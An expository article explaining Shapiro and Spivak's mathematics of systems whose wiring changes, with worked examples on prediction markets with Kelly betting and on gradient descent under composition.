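# Shapiro and Spivak's "Dynamic Categories, Dynamic Operads": a mathematics of systems whose wiring changes

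## What does it mean for a system's wiring to change, and how does the paper describe it?

A wiring diagram shows how the parts of a system connect. Each box stands for a part and has an interface, which consists of the outputs the part can produce and the inputs it can receive. Each line carries an output of one box to an input of another. A larger box around the diagram has its own interface, so the whole diagram can serve as a single part in a bigger one. Control engineers use such diagrams, as do epidemiologists who model how a disease moves through a population.

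In an ordinary wiring diagram, the lines stay fixed whatever travels along them, but in many real systems the connections change. When a team hires someone, people may start reporting to a different colleague. Cells in a body die or mutate under the influence of their neighbours. Training a neural network changes the strengths of the connections that the training data passed through. Spivak (2026), in *Interactions that reshape the interfaces of the interacting parties*, gives the example of water carving a deeper channel for itself as it flows. In *Dynamic organizational systems*, a talk on the same subject, Spivak (2023) asks what happens if one of the boxes outputs the phrase "I want to disconnect from p3". An ordinary diagram can transmit that message, but its wiring cannot change in response.

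Brandon Shapiro and David Spivak, both then at the Topos Institute in Berkeley, California, work in category theory, the branch of mathematics concerned with how things combine. Their 2022 paper, *Dynamic categories, dynamic operads*, defines structures whose connections change in response to what passes through them. It shows that a simple prediction market and a network trained by gradient descent are two such structures.

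### Where the paper came from

Spivak had been working towards this for some years. Spivak (2020), in *Poly*, dealt with machines that rewire themselves according to their collective state, and gave everyday examples such as a material whose bonds break under too much force and a company that switches supplier. Spivak (2021), in *Learners' Languages*, started from an existing categorical account of deep learning and recast its "learners" as machines whose output is itself a pattern of connection. He gathered all such machines into one mathematical structure, which he called Sys in one version of the paper and Org in another. Org, the name that lasted, is short for "organization", as Sophie Libkind explains in the note *Three Views on Org* (2024).

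Org became central to the joint paper. Shapiro and Spivak posted the first version to arXiv on 8 May 2022, and Shapiro presented the work at the Applied Category Theory conference that year. His slides, *Dynamic Operads for Evolving Organizations* (2022), begin with charts of the Topos Institute before and after it hired him, with a note that they do not accurately depict its internal structure. Shapiro and Spivak reversed the paper's title to *Dynamic Operads, Dynamic Categories* in the revision of 31 July 2023.

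The paper's introduction is unusual for mathematics. Shapiro and Spivak ask the reader to look away from the page, think of some things that interact, and consider whether they ever stop, whether they start again, and what decides this. Then they sketch a worldview in which everything that makes sense to us is a collective of interacting parts, which may be collectives themselves. Their examples include a cell, an airport, a sentence and a grain of sand. In what they call "full-on woo", they also suggest that the motives that organize two authors into a paper-writing unit may be of the same nature as those that organize each author into a body.

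Shapiro and Spivak do not assert any of this, and invite the reader to treat the worldview like a fictional film. They say they cannot give a reasonable account of the claim about motives, so they do not make it. They offer instead an "accounting system", a notation precise enough that someone who believed the claim could try to spell it out and others could question it. Spivak uses the phrase for mathematics more generally. In a seminar a few months earlier, *Categorical Interaction in the Polynomial Ecosystem*, Spivak (2022) described mathematical subjects as accounting systems, which track money in finance and the movement of matter in physics. The philosophy motivates the paper, but the theorems do not depend on it.

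### Interfaces and fixed wiring

The paper uses three structures from category theory, called categories, monoidal categories and operads. A category consists of objects and arrows between them, with a rule that joins an arrow from a to b and an arrow from b to c into one arrow from a to c. The rule must be associative, and every object must have an identity arrow, which leaves any arrow it is joined to unchanged. In a monoidal category, objects and arrows can also be placed side by side, so that two processes running in parallel count as one. An operad consists of operations that each take many inputs and give one output. The outputs of several operations can be the inputs of another, and the whole counts as a single larger operation.

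Shapiro and Spivak write a part's interface as a polynomial. In the simplest case, A y^B, the coefficient A is the set of possible outputs and the exponent B is the set of possible inputs. A polynomial with several terms describes a part whose possible inputs depend on what it has just output. For example, a program might either send a server a log-in request or quit. A log-in request has two possible replies, success and failure, and quitting has none, so the interface is y^2 + 1, where the 1 stands for y^0. Category theorists call each possible output a position, and each input that can arrive at that position a direction.

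The letter y stands for any set. Replacing it with a set S turns y^2 + 1 into S^2 + 1. An element of S^2 + 1 is either a log-in request together with one element of S for each of the two replies, or a request to quit. Because a polynomial turns sets into sets in this way, its full name is a polynomial functor. We will use this substitution to introduce states later.

Shapiro and Spivak place two parts side by side using the Dirichlet product, written ⊗. An output of the combined interface is a pair of outputs, and an input is a pair of inputs, so A y^B ⊗ C y^D is AC y^(BD), where AC means the set of pairs. Ordinary multiplication would add the exponents, which would describe a combined part that receives an input for only one of its components at a time.

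A map of polynomials from an inner interface p to an outer interface q is a fixed wiring. It turns each output of p into an output of q, and each input that q can then receive into an input for p. The input to p may also depend on what p has just output, which lets inner parts receive one another's outputs. Spivak illustrates this with a plant, such as a power plant or a car, and its controller. The plant has interface C y^(AB), so it outputs a reading from C and receives a pair, with one element from outside and one from the controller. The controller has interface B y^C, and the box around both has interface C y^A. The map passes only the plant's reading out of the box. When an input a arrives from outside, the map combines it with the b and c that the parts have just output, and delivers (a, b) to the plant and c to the controller.

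### Wiring that has a state

For any two interfaces p and q, there is a polynomial [p,q] whose positions are the maps from p to q, so a machine with interface [p,q] outputs wirings. The directions of [p,q] at a map φ are pairs (i, j), where i is an output of p and j is an input that q can receive when its output is φ(i). Such a pair is a complete record of what flows through the wiring in one round, because φ then determines q's output and p's input.

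A coalgebra on a polynomial p is a set S of states with a function from S to p(S). By the substitution rule above, an element of p(S) is an output together with a next state for each input possible at that output. So a coalgebra is a machine whose current state determines its output and the next state each possible input leads to.

A coalgebra on [p,q] is therefore a machine whose output is a wiring and whose input is whatever has just flowed through that wiring. Shapiro and Spivak break it into two functions. The action, act, gives the map act_s from p to q in force in each state s. The update, upd, gives the next state from the current state and the pair (i, j). Samantha Jarvis, who worked on the subject at the Topos Institute in the summer of 2023, calls such a coalgebra a dynamic arrangement in her post *Building dynamic structures* (2024).

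Libkind compares the arrangement to a middle manager. Subordinates report to the manager, who reports upwards, receives instructions from above, and passes inputs down. The manager's state determines how all of this happens, including how the subordinates talk to each other. That state changes depending on what the manager receives.

Jarvis describes two parts that can be wired together in two ways. Here is a version of that example small enough to work by hand. Part 1 outputs one of two messages, "keep" or "swap", and receives one bit. Part 2 outputs two bits and receives only a clock tick. The outer box outputs part 1's message and part 2's first bit, and also receives only the tick. As polynomials, part 1 is 2y^2, part 2 is 4y, the two parts side by side are 8y^2, and the outer box is 4y.

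The arrangement has two states. In state 0, the wiring sends part 2's first bit to part 1, and in state 1 it sends the second bit. "Swap" flips the state, and "keep" leaves it unchanged. In this example, part 2 always outputs (0,1), and the arrangement starts in state 0.

| Round | State at the start | Part 1 outputs | Part 2 outputs | Part 1 receives | State at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
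| 1 | 0 | swap | (0,1) | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | keep | (0,1) | 1 | 1 |

Part 2 did the same thing in both rounds, but part 1 received 0 in the first and 1 in the second. If part 1 had output "keep" in round 1, the state would have stayed at 0 and part 1 would have received 0 again in round 2. The "swap" message changed the wiring one round later, because the old wiring was still in place when it carried the message.

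The definition allows far more than these two wirings. A map from the inner interface to the outer one assigns to each of the parts' eight joint outputs one of four outer outputs and one of two bits for part 1. There are therefore 8^8, or 16,777,216, such maps, and a dynamic arrangement could move among any of them. Only a few correspond to lines on a diagram, because lines can copy, drop or forward a value but cannot compute a new one from it.

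In one sense, nothing here is ever rewired. Two results in *Learners' Languages* together imply that a coalgebra on [p,q] with state set S is the same thing as a single fixed map from S y^S ⊗ p to q. The extra part, S y^S, is a memory cell that outputs the current state and receives the next one. In the example, the cell holds a 0 or a 1 and a fixed switch reads it. The effective connection between parts 1 and 2 changes, but the rule by which it changes stays fixed. The interfaces stay fixed too, a restriction that Spivak's later work removes.

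An arrangement is static when its update always returns the state it started from. The simplest static arrangement has a single state and is just a map of polynomials, so even a logic gate counts as an arrow in Org, as Spivak notes. A machine with interface p is an arrangement with no parts inside it. Much of the framework's appeal is that parts, fixed wirings and changing wirings are all the same kind of object.

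### Combining arrangements, and the condition on them

Org has interfaces as its objects and dynamic arrangements as its arrows. When an arrangement from p to q is joined with another from q to r, the states of the combined arrangement are all pairs (s, s′), with one state from each. Its wiring in a given state is the first arrangement's wiring followed by the second's. Each arrangement then updates its state based on what passed through it. The first uses the output of p and the input that the second's wiring sent back to it, and the second uses the output of q and the input from r's surroundings.

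Suppose the box from the keep/swap example sits inside a second box that shows only a single bit. The outer arrangement has two states, "plain" and "inverted". It passes the bit on unchanged when plain and reversed when inverted, and it switches states whenever the message "keep" passes through. Starting from (0, plain), the two rounds in the table take the combined system to (1, plain) and then to (1, inverted). Part 2's second bit never reaches the outer arrangement, so it has no effect there. Arrangements can also be combined side by side, and their states again form pairs.

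Spivak's *Compositional Dynamics in Learning and Mechanics* (2026) leaves this construction unchanged but writes Org as PC, for polynomial coalgebras, and derives it from a standard categorical recipe. The 2022 paper treats Org as a "monoidal double category", in which fixed maps of polynomials are a second kind of arrow alongside the arrangements. Shapiro and Spivak include this second kind to define maps from one dynamic structure to another.

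In short, the paper defines a dynamic thing as a thing enriched in Org. "Thing" can mean a category, an operad, a monoidal category or another structure of that family. Shapiro and Spivak leave it open on purpose because they would rather not force every system into one structure. An ordinary category has a set of arrows between any two objects, and enrichment replaces that set with something that has more structure. In a dynamic category, every object a has an interface p_a, and the arrows from a to b are the states of an arrangement from p_a to p_b. Each arrow is then a wiring that can turn into another arrow when something flows through it. Nested groups are described with an operad. For example, filling the two slots of an operation with operations that have three slots and two slots gives one operation with five. A dynamic operad attaches an arrangement to each of these.

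A category's own rule for joining arrows must be compatible with both action and update. For the action, the wiring of a joined arrow must be the first arrow's wiring followed by the second's. For the update, joining two arrows and then updating the result must give the same arrow as updating each one and then joining them. Identity arrows must pass everything through unchanged and must never update to anything else.

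The half about updates is the demanding one, and a little arithmetic shows why. Let every part output a number and receive only a tick, and let each arrow multiply the passing number by a weight. Joining weights 2 and 3 gives weight 6. Now try the rule that every weight grows by 1 after each round. Updating first gives 3 and 4, which combine to 12. Combining first gives 6, which updates to 7. The rule fails. Squaring works: 2 and 3 become 4 and 9, which combine to 36, and 6 squared is also 36. Squaring also leaves the identity weight, 1, where it is. (Neither rule responds to the numbers that pass, which keeps the sums short. A responsive rule faces the same test for every possible flow.)

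Org on its own avoids this problem because it keeps the pair (2, 3). A dynamic category replaces the pair with the single arrow 6, which could also have come from 1 and 6. Under the add-one rule, the first pair leads to 12 and the second to 14, so the number 6 does not determine what happens next. The condition requires that the composite always determine this. If we define every composite as the full list of its components, the condition holds automatically, so we learn something about the system from it only when the composite is simpler than the list.

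When this property holds, a group of parts can stand in for a single part without anyone tracking what is inside, and opening the group up again gives the same behaviour. Shapiro and Spivak describe this as removing abstraction barriers between nested layers. Almost any rule with states satisfies the definition of a dynamic arrangement, so the definition alone cannot guarantee the property. Each proposed system needs its own proof that its way of learning is preserved under composition. The paper gives two such proofs, one for the reputations in a prediction market and one for the weights in a network trained by gradient descent.

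## How does a prediction market fit, and what does the theorem about it say?

The prediction market is a dynamic operad, the kind of dynamic structure that suits groups made of smaller groups. A dynamic operad has one interface, p, which every member and every group shares. For each number n, it has a dynamic arrangement from n copies of p, side by side, to a single copy. The arrangement's states form the set S_n, and each state is one way for n members to act as one. A nesting rule combines a state for a group of teams with a state for each team into one state for all the members. In the slides for their 2022 talk, Shapiro and Spivak call this "nested abstraction". As in any dynamic structure, the rule must respect both action and update.

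The smallest example has interface y, which has one possible output and one possible input. It can carry no information, so each state has only one possible successor. A dynamic operad on y is therefore an ordinary operad together with a map to itself that preserves nesting. In the market, by contrast, the next state depends on what people predicted and what then happened.

### Trust weights

A prediction market has a finite set X of possible outcomes, such as rain and no rain. Each member reports a probability for every outcome and later learns which outcome occurred. Shapiro and Spivak write this interface as Δ⁺_X y^X, where Δ⁺_X is the set of probability distributions over X that give every outcome a positive probability. A group of members also reports one distribution and learns one outcome, so it has the same interface as a member and can be a member of a larger group.

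A state for n members is a list of n positive trust weights that add up to 1. The group's forecast is the average of the members' reports, weighted by trust, and the wiring passes the outcome back unaltered to everyone. The weights then change by this rule:

new weight of a member = (old weight × probability the member gave to the outcome) / (probability the group gave to the outcome)

Members gain trust if they gave the outcome a higher probability than the group did, and lose trust if they gave it a lower one. Dividing by the group's probability keeps the total trust at 1.

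Without the ban on zeros, the rule would divide by zero if every member of a group gave probability zero to what happened. If only one member did so, that member would drop to zero trust and never recover, because every later update multiplies the old weight. Shapiro and Spivak say in a footnote that readers should interpret the ban as "both humility and good strategy" on the forecasters' part.

The construction does not restrict how members arrive at their reports. A member could be a meteorologist, a computer model that learns, or a device that reports the same number every day. The operad contains ways of combining forecasters, but no forecasters. Formally, S_0 is empty, because an empty list of weights adds up to 0 rather than 1.

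### Updating a group of groups

Suppose a group consists of two teams and gives each a trust of 1/2. Team 1 has two members, Ana and Ben, whom it trusts equally. Ana gives rain a probability of 0.8 and Ben gives it 0.4, so the team's forecast is 0.6. Team 2 has one member, Carl, who gives rain 0.2. The group therefore forecasts 0.4.

It rains, so at the upper level team 1's trust becomes (1/2 × 0.6)/0.4 = 3/4, and team 2's becomes 1/4. Inside team 1, Ana's trust becomes (1/2 × 0.8)/0.6 = 2/3, and Ben's becomes 1/3. A member's trust within the whole group is the team's trust times the member's trust within the team. The last column of the table shows the result of updating all three people as one group, without teams.

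| Member | Overall weight before | Probability of rain | Weight after, level by level | Weight after, as one flat group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 | 0.8 | 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 | (1/4 × 0.8)/0.4 = 1/2 |
| Ben | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 | 0.4 | 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4 | (1/4 × 0.4)/0.4 = 1/4 |
| Carl | 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 | 0.2 | 1/4 × 1 = 1/4 | (1/2 × 0.2)/0.4 = 1/4 |

The two methods agree. If all three make the same reports the next day, the group's forecast will be 0.55 instead of 0.4, because only the wiring has changed.

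Theorem 4.1 in *Dynamic Operads, Dynamic Categories* generalizes this to any finite set of outcomes and any number of teams of any size. Because nesting is associative, it also covers teams within teams. Mathematicians already knew that lists of weights form an operad when they nest by multiplication, so the proof only has to cover action and update. The action is easy to check because an average of averages is a single average with the weights multiplied, and the outcome reaches every member whether or not it passes through a team first.

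For the update, let μ_i be the group's trust in team i, and let ν_ij be that team's trust in its member j. Let g_ij be the probability that this member gave to the outcome that occurred. Write T_i for the probability team i gave it and G for the probability the whole group gave it. Updating level by level and then multiplying gives

(μ_i T_i / G) × (ν_ij g_ij / T_i) = μ_i ν_ij g_ij / G.

The right-hand side is what the flat update gives. The only arithmetic in the proof is cancelling the team's forecast T_i, which appears once as the team's reward and once as the standard against which the team judges its own members.

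Other sensible-looking rules fail, though the paper does not test any. In the rain example, suppose the group squares each probability before reweighting, to reward accuracy more sharply. The flat update gives Ana, Ben and Carl weights of about 0.727, 0.182 and 0.091, while updating level by level gives 0.72, 0.18 and 0.10. The results differ because Team 1's forecast of 0.6 squares to 0.36, but the average of its members' squares is 0.40. Grouping therefore gives the team less credit than its members would have earned separately, which raises Carl's weight.

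The paper's rule is still not the only one that satisfies the condition. Other rules could multiply each weight by some function f of the probability given to the outcome and then rescale the weights to add up to 1. For these rules, the cancellation works only if f of a team's average always equals the average of f over its members, so the graph of f has to be a straight line. This allows adding 1 to every probability before reweighting, which makes the weights change more slowly, and it also allows never changing the weights. Justifying the paper's rule in particular requires a reason from outside the operad, which betting provides.

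### Why it is a market

The name "prediction market" makes sense if we read trust as money, though nobody in the model buys or sells anything. Shapiro and Spivak thank the mathematician Scott Garrabrant for teaching them about Kelly betting, which partly inspired the construction. A Kelly bettor chooses stakes to maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth, which over many bets is the same as maximizing its growth rate.

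Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, analyzed a market in which everyone bets this way. The traders bet on a contract that pays 1 if an event happens and has a price m between 0 and 1. A trader whose probability p is above the price stakes a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of their wealth on the event, and one whose probability is below it stakes a fraction (m − p)/m against the event. Beygelzimer and colleagues proved that the bets balance when the price is the wealth-weighted average of the traders' probabilities. If the event happens, each trader's wealth is multiplied by p/m. The price and the wealth update are the dynamic operad's forecast and update, with wealth in place of trust.

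In the rain example, Ana and Ben start with wealth of 1/4 each and Carl with 1/2, which are their overall weights. The price of rain is 0.4. Ana stakes 2/3 of her wealth on rain, Ben stays out because he agrees with the price, and Carl stakes half of his wealth, which is 1/4, against rain. It rains, and Ana wins Carl's 1/4. They finish with 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the same values as earlier in the example.

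When everyone has the same wealth, the price is the average of their beliefs, which is the case *Condorcet Markets* (2023) covers. For more than two outcomes, *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (Beuoy, 2026) returns to John Kelly's 1956 result that, at fair odds, the best strategy is to divide all one's wealth among the outcomes in proportion to one's probabilities, whatever the odds are. Ana would put 0.2 on rain and 0.05 on no rain. Together the three bettors put 0.4 of the money on rain, and if it rains, those who bet on it share the whole pot in proportion to their bets. A bettor who follows this strategy never needs to know the price, so Shapiro and Spivak can leave it out of what members receive.

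The update is also Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. If a member's weight is the prior probability that this member's forecasts are the right ones, the new weight is the posterior probability. On this reading, Theorem 4.1 is an elementary fact about probability. The chance that Ana is right equals the chance that someone in team 1 is right times the chance that it is Ana, given that it is someone in team 1, and updating the two factors separately is the same as updating their product. Shapiro and Spivak add a definition under which this fact and the chain rule of calculus are instances of one condition.

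Beygelzimer and colleagues also simulated a market of 100 Kelly bettors with equal starting wealth and random, fixed beliefs about an event whose true probability was 0.5. Over 150 rounds the price closely followed the proportion of rounds in which the event had happened. In one run, after the event had happened in 10 of the first 15 rounds, the wealthiest bettors were those who believed its probability was near 2/3. The distribution of wealth matched the beliefs that a single Bayesian would have held after the same rounds, having started with every probability equally likely.

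They proved a stronger guarantee, which holds even if an adversary picks the outcomes. It is stated in terms of log loss, where a forecaster who gave probability p to what happened has a loss of ln(1/p). Over any number of rounds, the market's total loss exceeds that of any one trader by at most ln(1/w), where w is the trader's starting share of the wealth. Theorem 4.1 extends this to nested groups, because a nested group makes the same forecasts as a flat group with the multiplied weights. Ana starts with an overall weight of 1/4, so the group's total loss can never exceed hers by more than ln 4, or about 1.39. Half of this, ln 2, comes from her team's starting weight of 1/2 in the group, and the other half from her own starting weight of 1/2 in the team.

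### What the model leaves out

Members report without seeing a price, whereas real traders see one and many adjust to it. Traders commonly stake only half of what the Kelly formula recommends. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to full Kelly betting with a belief halfway between the trader's own and the market's. Half-Kelly betting breaks the composition condition. In the rain example, the flat update gives weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375, and the level-by-level update gives about 0.365, 0.260 and 0.375. (This calculation, like the one with squares, is not in the papers.) The results differ because Ana and Ben lean towards their own team's forecast of 0.6 when they bet inside the team, but towards 0.4 in the flat market. Team 1's arrangement receives only its members' reports and the outcome, so it cannot use the wider group's price.

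Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that, in theory, a rational trader facing other rational traders should adopt the market's belief completely and not trade, because the price already contains at least as much information as any one person has. People trade anyway. This puzzle doesn't arise in a model where members report their beliefs without looking at one another's.

The model also doesn't cover whether reports are honest. Beygelzimer and colleagues assume that traders ignore their own effect on the price, which is reasonable in a large market but less so in a team of two. Suppose Ana knows what Ben and Carl will report and wants to maximize the expected logarithm of her overall weight. By the formulas above, she does best to report about 0.71 instead of the 0.8 she believes. If she instead wants to maximize her expected weight, she does best to report a number as close to 1 as the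 rules allow. The theorem holds in either case because it concerns reports, not beliefs, but the group's forecast is no longer an average of its members' beliefs.

Forecasters can't join or leave the group. An update turns a list of n weights into another list of n weights, and no weight can reach zero, so even a very poor forecaster stays in the group with a tiny weight. Adding a newcomer would require an arrangement with one more member and a rule for how much weight to take from everyone else, and the definition of a dynamic operad provides for neither.

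Finally, trust changes only when an outcome arrives. A group that forecasts the climate of 2100 will learn nothing about its members for decades, or ever if nobody checks the forecasts. Beuoy partly avoids the wait by letting bettors trade again whenever their forecasts change, and valuing their bets at the current price. In his example, Bob and Alice each start with $50 before a basketball game. Bob gives the home team an 80% chance and Alice gives it 50%, so the price is 65%. After the first quarter Bob lowers his forecast to 50%, and the price falls to 50% too. His holdings are now worth $45 and Alice's are worth $55, with three quarters still to play. A dynamic operad for such a market would need states that record outstanding bets as well as trust, and a new proof of nesting. Even then, the bettors would be judging one another by how opinion moved, which is a useful guide only if opinion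 moves towards the truth.

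## How does deep learning fit, and what does the chain rule contribute?

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Gradient descent trains it by running it on an example, comparing its output with the correct answer, and adjusting the parameters by a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Most networks consist of smaller functions called layers, each passing its output to the next. A training program can treat the network as one large function, or it can train each layer separately, using a message from the layer after it. The composition condition, which the market met for groups of groups, requires both methods to give the same new parameters.

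Fong, Spivak and Tuyéras (2017), in *Backprop as Functor*, asked when two learning algorithms can be joined into one. Suppose the first learns a function from A to B and the second a function from B to C. The joined algorithm trains on pairs (a, c). The second algorithm can train on the first one's current output together with c, but the pair doesn't include an element of B for the first to use as its target. The second algorithm supplies this target through a "request function", which sends back a more suitable input. A learner therefore has a set of parameters, a function that uses them, an update rule and a request function. Learners form a monoidal category.

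In their main theorem, Fong and colleagues prove that turning layers into learners and then joining them gives the same result as joining the layers and then turning the whole network into a learner. The theorem requires an error function with an invertible derivative, such as squared error, because the inverse converts a gradient into a requested value. It doesn't cover cross entropy, a common alternative, because the derivative of cross entropy is undefined at outputs of exactly 0 and 1, but the method still works for networks whose outputs stay strictly between those values.

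The central calculation was already known when Shapiro and Spivak took it up. In *Dynamic Categories, Dynamic Operads*, layers send back the gradient itself, so there is no need to invert anything or choose an error function. The paper also treats a network with its current weights as an arrow in a dynamic structure, so the same general definition covers both gradient descent and the prediction market.

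### Arrows with many inputs and many outputs

An operad suits a group that reports one forecast, but a network layer usually has several outputs, and the next layer may use all of them. Shapiro and Spivak therefore use a dynamic monoidal category, where joining arrows end to end and placing them side by side must each respect action and update.

Deep learning needs only a simple case, called a PRO, where every object is some number of copies of one interface. For each m and n there is a dynamic arrangement from m copies to n copies, and each of its states is a box with m wires going in and n coming out. Connecting such boxes in any loop-free diagram gives another box.

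For gradient descent, the shared interface outputs a real number and receives a real number as feedback. The network is the wiring, so data travels from the inner interface to the outer one and feedback travels back. A state with m inputs and n outputs consists of:

- a number M, which is how many parameters it has;
- a differentiable function f, which takes M parameters and m inputs and returns n outputs;
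- a list p of the M current parameter values.

The action runs f forward on the inputs x. When feedback y arrives, the action multiplies it by the transpose of f's derivative. The derivative, Df, is a table of how fast each output changes with each parameter and each input. Its transpose turns n items of feedback into M + m items, one for each parameter and each input. The input part goes back to whatever supplied x. The update uses the other part:

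new p = p + ε × (parameter part of (Df)ᵀy)

Here ε is a learning rate fixed in advance for every box. The sign is positive because the feedback is the correct output minus the current one, so it points towards the correct answer. Only p changes, while M and f stay the same throughout training.

Boxes without parameters fit the same definition. A box that copies x to two places sends back the sum of the feedback from both. Fong and colleagues use such a box to describe weight tying, where several parts of a network share one parameter.

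### Two layers

Let the first layer compute f(x) = px and the second g(z) = qz, with p = 2 and q = 3. The input is x = 1, the target is 5 and the learning rate is 0.1.

The first layer outputs 2 and the second outputs 6, so the feedback is 5 − 6 = −1. The derivative of qz with respect to q is z, which is 2, so q becomes 3 + 0.1 × 2 × (−1) = 2.8. The derivative of qz with respect to z is q, which is 3, so the first layer receives the feedback 3 × (−1) = −3. The derivative of the first layer's output with respect to p is x, which is 1, so p becomes 2 + 0.1 × 1 × (−3) = 1.7.

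The whole network computes the single function qpx, whose derivatives with respect to q and p are px = 2 and qx = 3. Multiplying each by −1 and by 0.1 gives the same changes, −0.2 and −0.3. After these changes, the network outputs 2.8 × 1.7 = 4.76 on the same input, which is closer to 5 than 6 was.

A learner from the 2017 paper would reach the same weights by passing a different message between layers. With squared error, the second layer requests the value −1 instead of the 2 it received, and the first layer trains towards −1. Fong and colleagues interpret a request as a corrected input that would have reduced the error. Here the requested input would have increased the error, because an input of −1 gives an output of −3. The request is in the right direction but overshoots because it contains no learning rate. The overshoot doesn't harm training, because the first layer multiplies its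 own step by 0.1.

The market could multiply two trust weights and discard the originals, but the joined box has to keep both parameters because pairs with the same product can change differently in training. Weights of p = 1 and q = 6 also compute 6x, but the same training step changes them to 0.4 and 5.9, and the output to 2.36.

The joined box discards the boundary between the layers. The function qpx, with the same p and q, could also have come from a first layer 2px and a second layer qz/2. The value passed between them would be 4 and the feedback −1.5, but p and q would still become 1.7 and 2.8. The composition condition requires that the position of the boundary never affect the result.

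### What the chain rule proves

By Theorem 4.4, these boxes, with the rules for joining them and placing them side by side, form a dynamic PRO. Most of the proof is routine. An identity box has no parameters, so it cannot change, and boxes placed side by side do not affect each other. Running two joined boxes forward simply composes their functions.

That leaves the feedback and the update, and both follow from the chain rule, which says that the derivative of a composite function is the product of the derivatives of its parts. Take the first box's parameters and inputs together, and let z be the feedback to the second box. The whole network's feedback to them is

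Dfᵀ · π(Dgᵀ · z),

where π keeps the part of the second box's feedback that belongs to its inputs. This is exactly what the first box calculates from the message it receives. One portion of the result updates p and the rest continues upstream. The second box finds the update to q from its own derivative, as the whole network would.

In the example, the layers calculate (−1 × 3) × 1 and the single function calculates −1 × (3 × 1). Because joining is associative, the result extends to networks of any depth. It also applies to any differentiable functions, including ones unlike standard network layers.

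### Training rules that break the match

The layers must update simultaneously. Suppose the second layer first changes q to 2.8 and then uses the new value to calculate its message. The first layer receives −2.8 instead of −3, and p becomes 1.72. The single function gives 1.7, so the results no longer match. Composition in Org rules this out, because the wiring that carried the data forward also carries the feedback back, and the states change only afterwards.

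Gradient clipping, which Shapiro and Spivak do not discuss, can break it as well. Clipping prevents very large steps. One common version treats all the parameter gradients as a single vector and scales it down if its length exceeds a threshold. In the example the vector is (−2, −3), whose length is about 3.61. With a threshold of 1, the weights become q ≈ 2.945 and p ≈ 1.917. If each layer clips its own gradient instead, they become 2.9 and 1.9. To reproduce the first result, each layer would need the other's gradient, which is not in the message it receives. Clipping each parameter's gradient separately avoids the problem.

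The theorem also requires differentiable functions. The widely used function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, has no derivative at 0, so training software has to assign one, often 0. ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x everywhere, so its slope is 1. But software that assigns 0 and calculates the slope piece by piece gets 0 at x = 0.

### What the theorem leaves open

Theorem 4.4 does not guarantee that training improves a network. With a learning rate of 1 instead of 0.1, the example's weights become q = 1 and p = −1, and the output moves from 6 to −1. The error grows from 1 to 6, but the two methods of updating still agree. Fong and colleagues acknowledge that their framework also does not require a learner to converge on the function it is meant to learn.

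The theorem also doesn't address generalization, meaning performance on examples outside the training data. The feedback comes from outside the network, so someone has to choose the loss (the measure of error). Someone also has to choose the architecture, since f never changes, and networks that grow during training need a different construction. Knowing that the weights update consistently isn't enough to determine what a trained network has learned, or which of its parts is responsible for a particular answer.

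Shapiro and Spivak define a way to compare how different boxes behave over time. For any interface there is a largest dynamic PRO, whose states are infinite trees. A tree records what a box does now and what it would do after every possible sequence of data and feedback. The weights (p, q) = (2, 3) and (1, 6) behave the same now but have different trees. The weights (2, 3) and (−2, −3) have the same tree, because the two minus signs cancel at every step. Having the same tree is a precise definition of behaving the same under all future training, but it gives no practical way to check whether two large networks do.

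### Separating the diagram from the update rule

In the 2022 paper, gradient descent is part of the definition of the dynamic PRO, so a different training rule would need its own construction and proof. Spivak's June 2026 paper, *Compositional Dynamics in Learning and Mechanics*, instead uses a diagram and a separate rule called an integrator. The diagram specifies how the parts connect, their parameters, a "potential" (a quantity such as energy or loss), and a "response", which converts a gradient into a change in the parameters. The integrator determines what the system stores between steps and how the gradient changes it.

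Spivak proves that every integrator turns diagrams into dynamic arrangements in a way that respects composition, so for a new training rule it is enough to prove that the rule is an integrator. He treats it as essential that each box can compute its own update, a requirement that whole-network clipping fails. The rule must also give the same result after certain changes of coordinates, but this requirement can be weakened. Spivak conjectures that Adam, a popular method that adjusts each parameter's step size separately, qualifies under the weaker requirement, but he has not proved it.

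The simplest integrator stores only the parameters and subtracts the response to the gradient. It subtracts because the feedback is now the gradient of the loss, which points away from the target. If the response multiplies the gradient by a fixed learning rate η, the result is gradient descent, and the messages between layers are those of backpropagation, the standard method of computing gradients. A potential that depends on the weights adds regularization. For example, a potential of γ/2 times the sum of the squared weights shrinks every weight by a factor of 1 − ηγ at each step.

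The same integrator gives Newton's method if the response divides the gradient by the potential's second derivative. For the potential (q − 5)² at q = 3, the gradient is −4 and the second derivative is 2, so one step of Newton's method reaches 5, while one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 reaches 3.4.

Spivak derives Newton's method only for a single closed system, and this restriction matters for the two-layer network. With squared error, a Newton step for the whole network gives q ≈ 2.77 and p ≈ 1.85, while separate Newton steps for the two layers give q = 2.5 and p ≈ 1.67. The whole-network step uses a second derivative that involves both p and q, which neither layer can calculate alone. So although Newton's method follows from the same rule as gradient descent, it cannot always be carried out layer by layer.

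### Heat, waves and momentum

The 2026 paper also covers mechanics. Mathematically, a squared-error loss is a spring that pulls a prediction towards its label. Spivak uses the same kind of spring to join particles into a network, whose potential is the total energy in the springs.

With the integrator that stores only positions, this diagram gives the discrete heat equation, in which each value moves towards its neighbours' values and the differences fade. A second integrator also stores momentum. Each particle first moves according to its momentum, and the springs then change the momentum based on the new positions. With this integrator, the same diagram gives the discrete wave equation.

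Two particles are enough to show the difference. Both have mass 1, the spring constant is 1/4, and the particles start at 8 and 0 with no momentum. The table shows the first particle; the second particle's position is always 8 minus the first's.

| Step | Positions only (heat) | Positions and momentum (wave) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 6 | 8 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 4.25 | 0.5 |
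| 5 | 4.125 | −0.25 |

In the heat column the particle settles towards 4, the average, while in the wave column it passes 4 because it still has momentum when it gets there. The diagram, masses and spring are the same in both.

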